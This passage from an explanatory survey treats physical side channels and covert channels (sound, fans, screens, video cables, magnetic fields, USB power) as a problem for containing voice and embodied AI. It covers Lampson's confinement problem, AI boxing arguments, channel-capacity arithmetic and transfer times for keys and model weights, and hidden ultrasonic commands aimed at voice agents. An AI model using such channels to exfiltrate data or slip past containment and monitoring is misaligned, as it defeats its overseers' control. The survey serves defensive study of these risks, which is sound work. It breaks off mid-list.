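# Physical side channels as a containment problem for embodied and voice AI

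## What a physical side channel is and why it matters for containing AI

A running computer makes noise, gives off heat and radio waves, and draws a varying amount of power. A physical side channel is a path by which such effects leak information the computer is handling. *SoK* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025), a survey of leaks through sound, traces the concern to the TEMPEST standards of the 1950s, which dealt with radio leaks from Cold War cipher machines. These channels matter for containing AI because developers sometimes want to run an AI system in isolation, and unplugging the network does not close them.

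A voice agent is an AI system that listens, speaks and can act through connected tools. One might run on a computer that has no network cable, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, but does have the speaker and microphone the agent needs. On the same table lies a visitor's phone, which has a speaker, a microphone and a mobile connection. A network diagram would show no link between the two machines, but the phone can pick up what the computer plays, including sound too high for most adults to hear, and the computer can pick up what the phone plays. For useful information to reach the phone, something on the computer has to produce a signal or leak information by accident, and the phone has to be running software that makes it a receiver, a device that picks up a covert signal and decodes it.

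The computer in this example is air-gapped, meaning it has no network connection to any less trusted system. Under a standard definition, nothing physically connects the two systems, and people move any data between them by hand. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a message to a network-security mailing list, quotes Ben Wilson's suggestion to add the words "or wirelessly". With or without those words, the definition covers only connections that somebody installed, so it does not count the air in the room as a connection.

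### Accidental leaks and deliberate signals

A side channel leaks information by accident, while a covert channel is a path never meant for communication that a sender uses deliberately. A cooling fan that speeds up whenever the processor works with a cryptographic key is a side channel, because a listener can learn something about that work. The same fan becomes a covert channel if a program on the machine varies its speed to spell out a password. Researchers have built this kind of covert channel on air-gapped computers.

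The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes side channels from covert channels in much the same way. Its *side channel* entry, taken from NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI, describes an attacker who infers a secret from coincidental effects such as power use or electromagnetic emissions. Its *covert channel* entry requires two cooperating parties who break the security policy without exceeding their access rights. That last condition is important for AI agents because an agent with permission to play sound needs no further permission to play a sound that signals the phone.

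A leak can be a side channel even when the attacker deliberately makes the sound that reveals it. In an attack called SonarSnoop, a phone's speaker emits inaudible sound, its microphone records the echoes from the user's finger, and the attacker uses them to work out the unlock pattern. Wang and colleagues class this as an "active" side channel, since the sound is deliberate but the user's finger gives away the pattern by accident.

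Hidden commands, which a device obeys but people nearby do not notice, are a separate category. The best-known example, DolphinAttack, sends voice commands to speech recognisers as ultrasound (sound above roughly 20 kHz, beyond human hearing). Wang and colleagues call it signal injection and criticise a widely cited paper on voice assistants for classing it as a side channel. Even they do not apply the distinction consistently. They deny that Light Commands, which uses light to send commands to microphones, is a side-channel attack, but a page later they call it a "transducer side-channel attack".

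Distinguishing accidental leaks from deliberate signals matters because they call for different defences. Muffling a fan is probably real progress against an accidental leak, which does not adapt, but a deliberate sender can respond by slowing down, repeating itself or waiting for a quiet moment.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The theory of deliberate leaks dates to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which considers a customer who gives private data to a program, the "service", that belongs to someone else. Access controls can keep the service away from the customer's other files, but they can't stop it from passing on the data it was given for its work. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it can transmit information only to its caller. Lampson thought leaks were worse than ordinary malfunctions in one respect, because unlike wrong answers,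 they generally leave the customer with no evidence.

Some of Lampson's example leaks are straightforward, such as writing the data to a file that the owner reads later. Others use the system's normal operation. The owner must get a copy of the bill, so the service can encode information in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill cuts this to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero. The service can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, while a concurrent program measures the machine's performance to decode the message. Lampson wrote that this last channel is noisy and may be very slow, but that a suitable encoding gets the information through reliably however small the effect is, provided it is not zero. The same reasoning applies almost unchanged to sound and heat.

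Total isolation, under which the program makes no calls on any other program, is enough to prevent these leaks. Lampson called it "quite impractical", since even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed a three-part substitute.

- Any program that the confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well (he called this transitivity).
- The customer, not the service, decides what goes into every remaining channel, including the bill (masking).
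- The supervisor, the trusted core of the operating system, makes the program keep to those decisions, if necessary by slowing it down or generating pointless disk activity (enforcement).

If enforcement costs too much, the customer can accept some leakage and put a limit on how much the channels can carry.

All of this assumes that someone has listed the channels. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex software system, and finding them all in a room is harder. No supervisor stands between a loudspeaker and a phone across the table, so enforcement has to happen either in the device, before the sound leaves it, or in the room, with walls, shielding or a rule about phones.

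### From programs to AI systems

The philosopher David Chalmers discussed keeping an advanced AI inside a simulated world and "leakproofing" it. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, restated this as an "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure enclosure. The stated hope was only that confinement might delay harm while people benefited from the system. Chalmers held that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless" (quoted in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI*, 2020). It would be pointless because, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explains, the machine cannot help with any real problem if no information about the real world may cross the boundary. So any AI worth running has at least one output, and that output could carry hidden information, as the bill could in Lampson's example.

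Most of this literature is pessimistic. According to *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), its working conclusion is that a capable AI in a box will find its way out. That view rests partly on a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. *On Controllability of AI* concedes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs, but a laboratory has to contain a particular system on particular hardware. The rest of the case is argument about machines that nobody had built at the time, so it deserves more weight as a warning than as a forecast.

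*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) agrees that containment is no long-term solution but defends it as a way to test an AI that may turn out to be unsafe. The paper argues that airgapping is not enough, because disconnection does nothing to protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware. It lists reprogramming non-radio parts to act as radios among "extreme strategies", next to log files that hack their readers' brains. It treats ordinary software flaws as more pressing than physical channels, because every major sandboxing product it examined had had critical vulnerabilities within two years.

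They were probably right about priorities, but the radio did not belong with their other examples. By 2017 several laboratories had made unmodified computers transmit by radio through parts such as video cables, always with software that the researchers had written for the purpose. Only the idea of an AI system doing this of its own accord was speculative. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by the same three authors, had set stricter requirements for a container, which included blocking unintended inputs and outputs such as radio interference.

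Later work mostly mentions the physical problem without pursuing it. A survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), repeats Lampson's rules for AI and mentions that a physically isolated system might still manipulate its hardware to create covert channels. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a design for checking the traffic in and out of an AI computing cluster, requires physical air-gapping and calls it "a separate challenge". *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for AI agents, accepts that covert channels will remain and aims to make them narrow enough to monitor, which is Lampson's easier alternative. An exception is *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026), which lists ultrasonic and audible tones among the carriers a monitor should check in an agent's output.

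How much safety a narrow channel provides is disputed. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that limiting the number of leaked bits limits harm only under extra assumptions. An ordinary program does not favor damaging facts over random fragments of the record, but a sender that can reason can use its few bits to leak the one fact that matters, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis. If the sender and receiver already understand which yes-or-no question is at issue, one bit is enough to answer it. The paper grants that limiting the bits still limits the harm when the harm is spread over many bits, as in the theft of a large file. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are very large files, so a slow channel is a poor way to steal a model, but it may be perfectly adequate for leaking a yes-or-no answer.

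### Which way the information goes, and through what

Lampson cared about information getting out. An isolated AI system has three directions to guard.

- Into the system. A hidden command is the obvious case, but plain information can do damage too. Babcock and colleagues want to keep an AI under test from learning about its tripwires, the monitors that shut it down if it behaves dangerously.
- Out of the system. This includes accidental leaks and exfiltration, the moving of information out without permission.
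- Between two systems that their operators want to keep separate, such as two agents under test on neighbouring machines. Neither has to reach the outside world for the test to be spoiled.

Voice agents and robots stand out for the number of transducers they carry. Transducers are parts that turn electrical signals into physical effects, or physical effects into electrical signals. The fans and power supply of a server in a rack make noise, but the server usually has none of the items in the table below. The last two columns describe a typical arrangement; products differ.

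| Part | Usual direction | What the AI model typically decides | What the software beneath it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Out | The words, sometimes the tone of voice | Volume, filtering, the range of frequencies |
| Microphone | In | Little or nothing | When it records, what it filters out |
| Camera | In | Where to look, on a robot | Exposure, frame rate |
| Motion sensors | In | Little or nothing | How often they take readings, smoothing |
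| Motors | Out, as sound, vibration and visible movement | The task or the target position | Current, speed, exact timing |

Hardware components can do things they were not designed to do. A gyroscope is designed to measure rotation, but Stanford researchers recovered speech from one. According to Wang and colleagues, later work suggested that the vibrations reached the gyroscope mainly through the table top rather than the air.

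A voice agent's control over the sound it produces depends partly on the software between the model and the speaker. In many voice agents, the model writes text and a separate program turns it into speech, so the model cannot choose the sound's frequencies. (It could still hide a message in its choice of words, but the message would leak through the intended output, like Lampson's bill, rather than through a physical side channel.) A model that generates sound directly has more influence over the signal. An agent that can write and run code may be able to access the audio software itself, depending on what its sandbox, the restricted environment it runs in, allows. The published air-gap experiments generally start with malware already running on the machine with the access it needs, so their results do not transfer directly to a model that can only talk.

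### Two different threats

An outsider can use a physical channel against an AI system, or an AI system can use one itself. Discussions of AI containment tend to cite evidence about the first case as if it supported the second.

When an outsider plays a hidden command to a voice agent, the agent is the target of the attack. The attack needs only a microphone that registers the signal and software that acts on it, so it can work even if the model has no bad intent and limited capability. The model can even help with the defence, for example by asking the user to confirm before it unlocks a door.

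Much more has to be true for an AI system to be the sender. It needs a reason to signal, some awareness that the path exists, control over a suitable part, and a receiver that is listening. Babcock and colleagues take the reason from the "basic AI drives" thesis, which holds that an advanced AI with almost any goal will also seek to preserve itself and acquire resources. They allow that the thesis may be false and use it as a kind of upper bound on the difficulty. The receiver gets too little attention. A phone decodes covert signals only if it has software installed for that purpose, which requires an accomplice, an earlier intrusion or another AI system at the receiving end. A safeguard that depends on the model's cooperation gives little protection against this kind of sender, so the control has to be in the software or hardware beneath the model.

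The air-gap experiments fit neither description neatly. A human attacker gets malware onto the isolated machine, and the malware sends the data. An AI model on that machine might play no part. These experiments give good evidence that the path exists but none that a model would look for it.

The published evidence comes in several kinds, and they support different claims:

- Theory can put a ceiling on how much a channel carries. That may rule out the theft of a large file, but it cannot tell anyone whether a sender exists.
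- Laboratory demonstrations on computers, sensors and motors establish that a signal gets across at a stated distance and rate, usually with the researchers in charge of both ends.
- Controlled tests on voice assistants and speech models measure how often hidden commands succeed. These bear most directly on the outsider threat, for the devices and models tested.
- Observation of devices and agents in use is the only evidence of what happens outside the laboratory. Finding nothing is weak reassurance, for the reason Lampson gave: leaks seldom leave traces.
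- Designs and tests of defences show what a measure blocks and what it costs, for the channels that its designers thought to list.

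## How much information a physical channel can carry

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved in the 1940s that a noisy channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry information reliably. For a channel with a limited range of frequencies and steady random noise, the Shannon–Hartley formula gives that maximum:

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

- C is the capacity of the channel, in bits per second.
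- B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the range of frequencies that the signal can use.
- SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal at the receiver divided by the power of the noise there.
- log₂, the base-2 logarithm, converts that ratio into bits.

A telephone line uses a band about 4,000 hertz wide. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, the capacity is 4,000 × log₂(101), or about 26,600 bits per second. Engineers usually express such ratios in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. A ratio of 100 is 20 dB, equal strength is 0 dB, and a negative figure means the signal is weaker than the noise.

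No encoding can exceed the channel's capacity, and real devices fall short of it. A good enough encoding can get close with very few errors, but only with long delays. The capacity is zero only if the signal is zero, so the formula quantifies Lampson's remark that information gets through however small the effect is.

Shielding absorbs part of the signal before it reaches the receiver, while jamming adds noise. Both affect the rate only through the signal-to-noise ratio, so making the signal ten times weaker cuts the rate exactly as much as making the noise ten times stronger. Either one cuts the rate by a larger factor when the signal is already weak relative to the noise. For example, a 10 kHz band with a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB can carry about 67,000 bits per second. The first 20 dB of shielding reduces that to 10,000, the next 20 dB to about 144, and another 20 dB to about 1.4.

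A defender can also start from an acceptable rate and work backwards, as in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team. Limiting a band 1 GHz wide to 1 kilobit per second allows a millionth of a bit per second for each hertz, so log₂(1 + SNR) can be at most 0.000001. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) can therefore be at most 2^0.000001 − 1, about 0.0000007 or −62 dB, which means the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. If the two would otherwise be equal, 40 dB of shielding and 22 dB of jamming would be enough. The 22 dB of jamming alone would still leave about 10 million bits per second, because the band is so wide.

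The formula does not account for a receiver that knows the jamming noise in advance and can subtract it, so MIRI requires noise that the attacker cannot predict. The jammer also has to cover the whole band, since any gap in the noise is a usable channel.

### Transfer times

The table below gives transfer times, calculated by dividing message size by transmission rate. Real transfers would take longer because the calculation leaves out pauses and error-correction bits. The lower rate is very slow, and the higher one is the rate MIRI uses in its example.

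| Message | Size in bits | At 20 bits per second | At 5,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | 13 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| Command of 40 characters | 320 | 16 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| Page of text | 24,000 | 20 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Model with 70 billion parameters, one byte each | 560 billion | about 890 years | about 3.5 years |

Slow channels matter for keys, short messages and commands, but hardly at all for copying a large model. Compression does little to change this. At the higher rate, copying the 70-billion-parameter model would still take almost eleven months if it were compressed to a quarter of its size, and copying an uncompressed trillion-parameter model would take about 50 years.

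A developer's ideas take up much less data than its models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the techniques that make AI systems better. They think such a leak could save a rival years of work. If a technique fits on a page, a channel running at 20 bits per second can transmit it in under an hour.

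### Why a limit on the rate is not enough

The US government's old criteria for trusted computer systems sorted covert channels by speed, as Carrara's doctoral thesis *Air-Gap Covert Channels* (2016) recounts. Developers had to remove any channel faster than 100 bits per second, and had to audit those between 1 and 100 if they could not remove them. Anything below 1 bit per second was acceptable. The upper threshold came from the speed of computer terminals at the time. The reasoning was that a system should not be called secure if it leaks data as fast as a common terminal prints it. But a channel just under 1 bit per second can still leak a 256-bit key in less than five minutes.

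*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994), a paper from the US Naval Research Laboratory, gives two examples of how capacity can mislead. The first is a noiseless channel that takes one clock tick to send the first bit, two to send the second, four to send the third, and so on. Capacity is a long-run average, and here the average falls towards zero as the message grows, so the capacity is exactly zero. Yet the channel delivers a four-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. The second channel sends 100 bits without error in its first tick and only noise after that, so its capacity is also zero.

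They proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. The people responsible for a system decide how long a leaked message they would tolerate, and how quickly and accurately it could leak. To decide this, they have to consider what the secret is, which setting a limit in bits per second doesn't require.

Carrara distinguishes two kinds of system. A continuous-source system produces sensitive information so fast that the information is out of date by the time enough of it has leaked to do harm, so a rate limit protects it. A fixed-source system depends on a small secret that stays the same, such as a signing key, so a rate limit only delays the loss. A robot might well be both, with a live camera feed and a fixed login credential.

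For fixed secrets, Carrara recommends monitoring and asks how much a sender can leak before a monitor is likely to notice. In several mathematical models, the amount a sender can hide grows only with the square root of the number of times it uses the channel, a relationship called the "square root law". A sender that could hide 100 bits in an hour could hide about 1,000 in a hundred hours, rather than 10,000. A square root still grows without limit, so capping a leak at a fixed amount requires a time limit as well as good monitoring. Carrara therefore goes slightly too far in taking the law as evidence that good monitoring can provide such a cap. The law also assumes that somebody is monitoring the right medium.

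### A survey of every physical medium

MIRI's survey deals with a much harder opponent than a misbehaving voice assistant. It concerns a future AI treaty between rival states, in which one state owns a data centre and the other installs monitors on the cables that carry data in and out, to check what the AI chips inside are doing. The monitors are useless if data can bypass them, so the survey examines whether inspectors could close the other routes against a government willing to hide transmitters inside its own servers. It came out of a three-week research sprint, and its conclusions are expectations about a design that nobody had built.

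It lists these routes:

- radio waves and light, through the air or through hidden optical fibre
- sound in air
- sound in solids, such as server racks and floors
- sound in cooling water
- electrical signals in power cables
- electrical signals in cooling water
- people with physical access, who can carry a flash drive out or plant a bug.

The evidence for these figures is uneven. Experiments support most of the entries on sound, for example, while the figure for electrical signals in cooling water is the author's own calculation.

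MIRI claims that the number of independent channels is finite and that a list can cover them all. It admits that this is a strong claim and asks readers to attack it. Other lists give it some support. Carrara lists sound, light, seismic vibration, magnetism, heat and radio, and Guri (2024), in a paper on leaks from air-gapped computers, lists electromagnetic, electrical, optical, thermal and acoustic channels. MIRI mentions all of these somewhere. The claim is plausible for media because there are only so many physical ways to get a signal across a room. It is not plausible for the tricks that produce a signal within each medium, where Lampson's doubt about finding every channel still applies. A rule about which parts a program may use depends on a list of those tricks, unlike a metal wall.

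The survey mentions heat, magnetism, radioactivity and gravitational waves but sets them aside because their low frequencies keep data rates low. That is reasonable for bulk data, but it is a mistake for cryptographic keys, which are short enough to leak at low rates. Slowly changing magnetic fields pass through metal that stops faster ones, and one magnetic channel that MIRI cites carried 40 bits per second out of a metal enclosure that blocks radio. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take about six seconds to send.

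### The case for tolerating a small leak

MIRI proposes to tolerate a leak of a few kilobits per second, because eliminating leaks entirely would be very expensive. It expects that enclosures, jamming and inspections could hold the leak to that level for less than 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware. That rate is useless for synchronising the machines in a large training run and nearly useless for secretly running one model across several sites. It is also far too slow for stealing a model, as the table shows.

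This argument depends on counting all the leaks together. MIRI states its limit for each rack or pod (a group of racks), and a large data centre has many pods. If a hundred pods each leaked a different part of the same 70-billion-parameter model at 5,000 bits per second, the transfer would take 13 days instead of three and a half years. The old US criteria added up the rates of channels that an attacker could use in parallel. MIRI also wants a boundary around the whole building, and the tolerance probably makes sense only if that boundary has its own limit.

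The other half of the case is MIRI's assumption, taken from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, that the opponent is a "covert adversary". Such an opponent cheats wherever it can, but not at a high risk of discovery, because it loses if it is caught even once. This reverses the usual position in computer security, where the defender loses by making one mistake. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a later MIRI working paper, Cankaya writes that deterrence requires the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught to exceed the expected gain.

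The more often a sender transmits, the more likely it is to be caught. If each transmission carries a 1% risk of discovery, a sender that makes a hundred of them has a 63% chance of being caught at least once. The risk of discovery therefore deters long transfers, which the rate limit already makes impractical, more than the short ones that the limit allows.

Cankaya also points out that an anomaly does not reveal whether error or cheating caused it. A cheat can pass off a suspicious reading as a malfunction, and a verifier who treats every malfunction as cheating will wreck the agreement. Cankaya calls for tests to learn what false alarms usually look like, and for an agreed procedure that ends in a finding of either error or malice, but leaves the details open.

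### From an untrusted state to an AI agent

A channel's capacity does not depend on who uses it, so the same physics applies. The other assumptions need checking one at a time.

Many of the highest rates in the survey need purpose-built parts, such as ultrasonic transducers fixed to clean, flat metal with gel. Those rates overstate what an agent that can only run software could achieve, because it can use only the parts already in the machine. Yilmaz, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2020) study a case closer to this in *Communication Model and Capacity Limits of Covert Channels Created by Software Activities*. They model the signals that a program creates only through what it makes the computer do, and derive upper and lower bounds on the capacity.

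An agent without extra hardware may still have a fast channel. MIRI cites an experiment in which ordinary memory chips sent 300,000 bits per second by radio to a receiver at very close range. At that rate, sending the 70-billion-parameter model would take about three weeks. Even if the agent can't add hardware, an outside accomplice can improve the signal-to-noise ratio with a better antenna or microphone. A defender has to use shielding, noise or distance to keep rates as low as those in the table.

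The agent's operator is much better off than MIRI's inspectors, whose opponent owns the hardware and the site. A laboratory testing an agent can choose the computer, remove parts from it and decide who enters the room. Someone with a voice assistant in the kitchen has less control over visitors' phones, but still doesn't face an opponent who owns the building and can hide transmitters in it.

Tolerance of a few kilobits per second carries over to the theft of a large model, provided that the limit applies to the total. It fails for anything short, because a hidden command coming in or a password going out fits through such a channel in a fraction of a second. The problem is worse when the sender picks the one damaging fact, as Schroeder de Witt points out.

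The assumption that the sender loses if caught once is the weakest of these when the opponent is an AI agent. A government weighs the collapse of a treaty against what it might gain. An agent obeying an outsider's hidden command may not weigh consequences at all, and malware certainly doesn't. The threat of discovery might restrain an agent that has its own goals and cares about being shut down or retrained, but an operator can't count on that without knowing the agent's goals. Catching the sender also doesn't undo the leak of a key, so for small secrets the defender is in the usual position where a single failure is enough to lose.

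Users have to hear a voice agent, so the defender cannot push its loudspeaker's signal 62 dB below the noise. This problem hardly arises in a data centre. The telephone calculation shows that a modest band of clear sound can in principle carry 26,600 bits per second, several times what MIRI would tolerate. Filtering out inaudible frequencies narrows the band, but the defender still has to control what the agent plays within the audible part.

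## Laboratory demonstrations on air-gapped computers

The Shannon–Hartley formula gives a channel's maximum data rate only once someone has measured the channel's bandwidth and noise, and those values can't be looked up for a cooling fan or a video cable. Several laboratories have therefore built covert channels from ordinary computer parts and measured how much data they carry.

### How the experiments work

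In *PIXHELL Attack*, Guri (2024) divides an attack on an air-gapped network into three phases. Malware gets onto the isolated machine, gathers data worth stealing, and sends the data out. The experiments test only the last phase. The researchers install the sending program on a computer they own, place a receiver nearby (a phone, a second computer or an antenna), and test whether it can recover the message. In most cases they wrote the receiving software too.

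Papers on these demonstrations report a data rate, a distance and often a bit error rate, the share of bits that the receiver gets wrong. Even small error rates matter. If each bit independently has a 1% chance of arriving wrong, a 256-bit encryption key arrives intact only about 8% of the time. The sender can add redundant bits that let the receiver correct errors, but this lowers the data rate.

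A signal weakens with distance, so a sender has to transmit more slowly at long range to keep errors low. A paper's highest data rate and longest range therefore often come from different tests, and quoting them together overstates the channel's performance.

The experiments also differ in the rights that the sending program needs. Some programs need only an ordinary user's rights, while others need administrator rights, which amount to control of the whole machine and would usually also let an attacker switch off monitoring software.

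### Speakers and microphones

In *On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air*, Hanspach and Goetz (2014) sent messages between five ordinary business laptops using their built-in speakers and microphones. Most of the software came from a German military research department, which had developed it for communication under water, where radio hardly works. A first version of the paper came out in November 2013.

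Laboratory demonstrations began with two laptops facing each other in a corridor. In 2013, a signal just below the ultrasonic range crossed 19.7 metres at about 20 bits per second. A fully ultrasonic signal reached 8.2 metres at the same rate, partly because laptop audio hardware gets weaker above 20 kHz. Neither signal produced bit errors. Faster transmission was possible over short distances, but 20 bits per second worked best beyond five metres.

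They then spread the five laptops around an office and laboratory area, with 2.8 to 6.2 metres between neighbours. Each laptop needed a clear line of sight to the next, because attempts to bounce the signal off walls and doors failed. People who walked through the line of sight interrupted the connection, and the software then resent the message. Conversation in the room made little difference. Each message held up to eleven characters and took about six seconds per hop, so a message that made three hops arrived after 18 seconds.

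In a demonstration, the researchers put a program on one laptop that recorded everything its user typed. The other laptops relayed the keystrokes to a machine with an internet connection, which emailed them out. The isolated laptop could therefore be out of acoustic range of the attacker's machine, as long as there were other infected machines in between. At eleven characters every six seconds, the relay was slower than many people type but fast enough for passwords.

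Hanspach and Goetz also tested a defence, which is rare in these papers. A software filter that removed everything above 18 kHz stopped inaudible messages from any program that used the standard Linux sound system, though such a filter does not block audible messages. They proposed building the filter into the operating system, between programs and the audio hardware, and adding a detector for encoded signals.

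*MOSQUITO* (Guri, Solewicz and colleagues, 2018) showed that removing the microphones isn't enough if headphones or unpowered speakers remain. A speaker turns electrical signals into diaphragm movement, and a microphone does the reverse with much the same parts, so a speaker can work as a poor microphone. The audio chips in most PCs let software switch a headphone socket from output to input. If both are infected with malware, two computers without microphones can exchange data in near-ultrasound.

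The published rate of 10 to 166 bits per second depended on distance. At three metres, one pair of speakers carried 166 bits per second with 1% errors. Between four and nine metres, the team had to drop to 10 bits per second to get the same error rate. (The abstract gives the maximum range as nine metres, but the conclusion gives it as eight.) Two pairs of headphones could exchange data over about three metres. The signal was much weaker when the speakers did not point at each other.

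Most computer speakers sold today contain an amplifier, which lets signals through in one direction only. These speakers can send but can't listen. US government guidance from 1995 already recommended amplifiers for speakers in highly classified areas for this reason. Headphones rarely have one, so Guri and colleagues suggest putting the amplifier on the computer's audio chip. Their other countermeasures include

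- a ban on speakers and headphones
- disabling the audio hardware in the computer's firmware
- software that blocks the switch from output to input
- ultrasonic jamming or monitoring
- a filter that removes sound above 18 kHz.

The researchers warn that advanced malware can get around the software measures, so they designed the filter as a small circuit for the audio socket.

*SmartAttack* (2025) uses a smartwatch to pick up ultrasound from the isolated computer's speaker. The paper reports up to 50 bits per second and a range of over 6 metres, with malware on both the computer and the watch. Any rule about phones near sensitive computers should therefore cover watches too.

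### Machines without speakers

Some secure sites ban speakers, a measure the literature calls an "audio gap". *Fansmitter* (Guri, Solewicz and colleagues, 2016) transmits data from a computer without speakers by changing the speed of its cooling fans. A faster fan is louder and higher in pitch, and an infected phone in the same room can decode the changes.

The team tested this in a working computer laboratory with seven workstations, several network switches and the air conditioning on. The highest rate was 900 bits per hour, with the phone one metre away. At four and eight metres it was 600 bits per hour. These rates are extrapolated from very short tests. The fastest test sent eight alternating ones and zeros in 32 seconds, and the paper gives no error rates. The channel probably works at about that speed, but eight bits are too few to show how often a 256-bit key would arrive intact.

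People can hear a fan change speed. Guri and colleagues suggest that an attacker would transmit when nobody is in the room, or would keep the changes small and low in pitch. On the defending side, they list

- zones without phones or microphones
- software that controls the fan speed itself
- noise detectors, which give false alarms
- background noise to drown out the signal
- insulated cases, quieter fans or water cooling.

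They consider the physical measures too expensive for wide use.

PIXHELL produces sound from the screen. The coils and capacitors inside an LCD monitor vibrate slightly as the current through them changes, which people sometimes notice as a faint whine. Bright pixels need more current than dark ones, so a program can control the whine by changing the picture. Guri tested four screens at 5, 10 and 20 bits per second and reported a range of about two metres. The results are signal-to-noise ratios of 5 to 43 dB rather than error rates.

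The pattern on the screen is plainly visible. Dimming it until the screen looks switched off also weakens the sound, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 33–37 dB at full brightness to 4–6 dB at the darkest settings, and anyone who looks closely can still see the pattern. Guri admits this and again suggests transmitting at night. The proposed countermeasures are jamming, monitoring for unusual sounds, banning phones and laptops, and using software or an external camera to check the screen for suspicious patterns.

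### Radio

A wire that carries a rapidly changing current acts as a small antenna, and computers are full of such wires. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) uses the ones that connect the memory chips to the rest of the machine. A program can produce radio signals just by reading and writing memory, so removing peripherals doesn't prevent this. The paper reports 1,000 bits per second, received with an ordinary antenna and a software-defined radio (a receiver that does most of its decoding in software). That is fast compared with transmission by sound, but far slower than the 300,000 bits per second of the memory experiment that MIRI cites.

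Video cables are longer than the wires on a circuit board and make better antennas. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) describes images that make a video cable transmit in the format of LoRa, a long-range radio standard for low-power devices. The team achieved 21.6 kilobits per second and a maximum distance of 81.7 metres, according to Hackaday's *Video Cable Becomes Transmitter With TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025).

A group at Shandong University raised the rate several hundredfold a year later. Their technique, *TrojPix*, changes pixels in ways people can't see, either within a normal picture or while the screen appears to be off. They tested monitors from nine manufacturers and fifteen video cables, and reached a peak of 8.1 megabits per second and a maximum distance of 208 metres. They measured the peak rate and maximum distance separately, according to The Hacker News' *New TrojPix Attack Leaks Data From Air-Gapped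 Systems via Video Cable Emissions* (2026).

At the peak rate, sending the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier table would take about 19 hours instead of several years. That rate may hold only close to the machine, and a rack server that holds a large model often has no monitor attached. Even so, it is no longer safe to assume that every physical channel out of an unmodified computer is too slow for large files.

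According to SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (2026), the sender also needs no administrator rights or hardware changes, only a program that can draw on the screen. The countermeasures the article lists are keeping malware off the machine, shielding sensitive areas, and using fibre-optic video links, which carry light and so don't radiate.

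### Magnetic fields

In 2018 an experiment called ODINI used slowly changing magnetic fields to get data out of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio. Malware varied the load on the processor, which changed the current it drew and the magnetic field around it. A sensor outside the cage picked up the changes.

A comparison table in *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, by Xiao, Feng and Han, lists ODINI at 10 bits per second over 20 centimetres, a quarter of the rate that MIRI cites for a magnetic channel of this kind. Researchers who compile these tables want their own system to look good, and the figures don't always agree. For MAGNETO, a related experiment with a phone as the receiver, Xiao and colleagues list 0.2 bits per second, while a table in the SPECTER paper, discussed below, lists up to 5.

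Xiao and colleagues built MagWhisper, a magnetic channel that uses graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. A GPU under load can draw about 30 amperes through its power cable, which produces a magnetic field that a three-dollar sensor can detect. The sending program varies the kind of work it gives the GPU and needs only an ordinary user's rights. It can also leave the GPU idle part of the time to make the load look less suspicious, but it then sends data more slowly.

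The researchers tested three consumer graphics cards, normally with the sensor 10 centimetres from the computer's case. At slightly over 130 bits per second, the error rates were 1.2%, 1.3% and 3.0%. The abstract gives an error rate below 1.2%, which fits one of the three cards at best. When they moved the sensor to 35 centimetres, the error rate rose to 5.5%, presumably at their slower default speed of 72 bits per second. Their comparison table nevertheless lists 133 bits per second and 35 centimetres together.

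The more convincing tests sent personal data and private keys of a few hundred bytes through a 25-centimetre concrete wall and out of a Faraday cage. At 72 bits per second, the error rates were 2.7% through the wall and 0.9% from the cage. A reader could guess the few garbled letters in the text, but a key with wrong characters is useless. With error correction, everything arrived intact, but the rate fell to 41 bits per second, at which a 256-byte key would take about 50 seconds.

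MagWhisper's sending program also produces a radio signal, which the team received at 14 metres with a directional antenna and an error rate below 1%. A Faraday cage would block the radio signal but not the magnetic one. The paper proposes no countermeasures, but distance is an obvious one, since the magnetic signal had already degraded noticeably at 35 centimetres.

### USB power

The newest of these experiments uses USB power. Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) note in *SPECTER* that organisations often monitor the data that passes through USB but pay less attention to the power. An isolated computer can switch a USB device on and off, or tell it to save power, and someone outside can observe the effect. The researchers tried three ways of observing it.

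- A phone on charge notices whether it is charging. An Android phone with the attacker's app decoded 0.2 bits per second from a desktop running Ubuntu and 0.25 from a laptop running Windows. An iPhone gave the same rates, but a person had to watch its charging symbol.
- A person or a camera can watch a device react. On the Windows laptop, a mouse whose light went on and off carried 1 bit per second, while a webcam and a USB hub each managed 0.25. A keyboard and a headset adapter didn't work. On the Ubuntu desktop, none of the five devices did.
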